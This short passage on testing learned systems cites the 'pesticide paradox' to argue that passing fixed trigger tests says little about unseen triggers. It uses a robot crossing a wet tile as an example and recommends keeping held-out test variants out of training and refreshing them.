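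Passing a set of trigger tests provides little evidence about unknown triggers. Koopman, Kane and Black describe the "pesticide paradox": when developers debug a system until it passes a set of tests, it is free only of the bugs those tests can find. A robot may learn to carry a full bottle across the one wet tile in the test room and still fall on a tile with a different glaze. Developers should therefore keep some variants of each trigger, such as other tiles and bottles, out of training, and replace these variants after using them to choose between policies.
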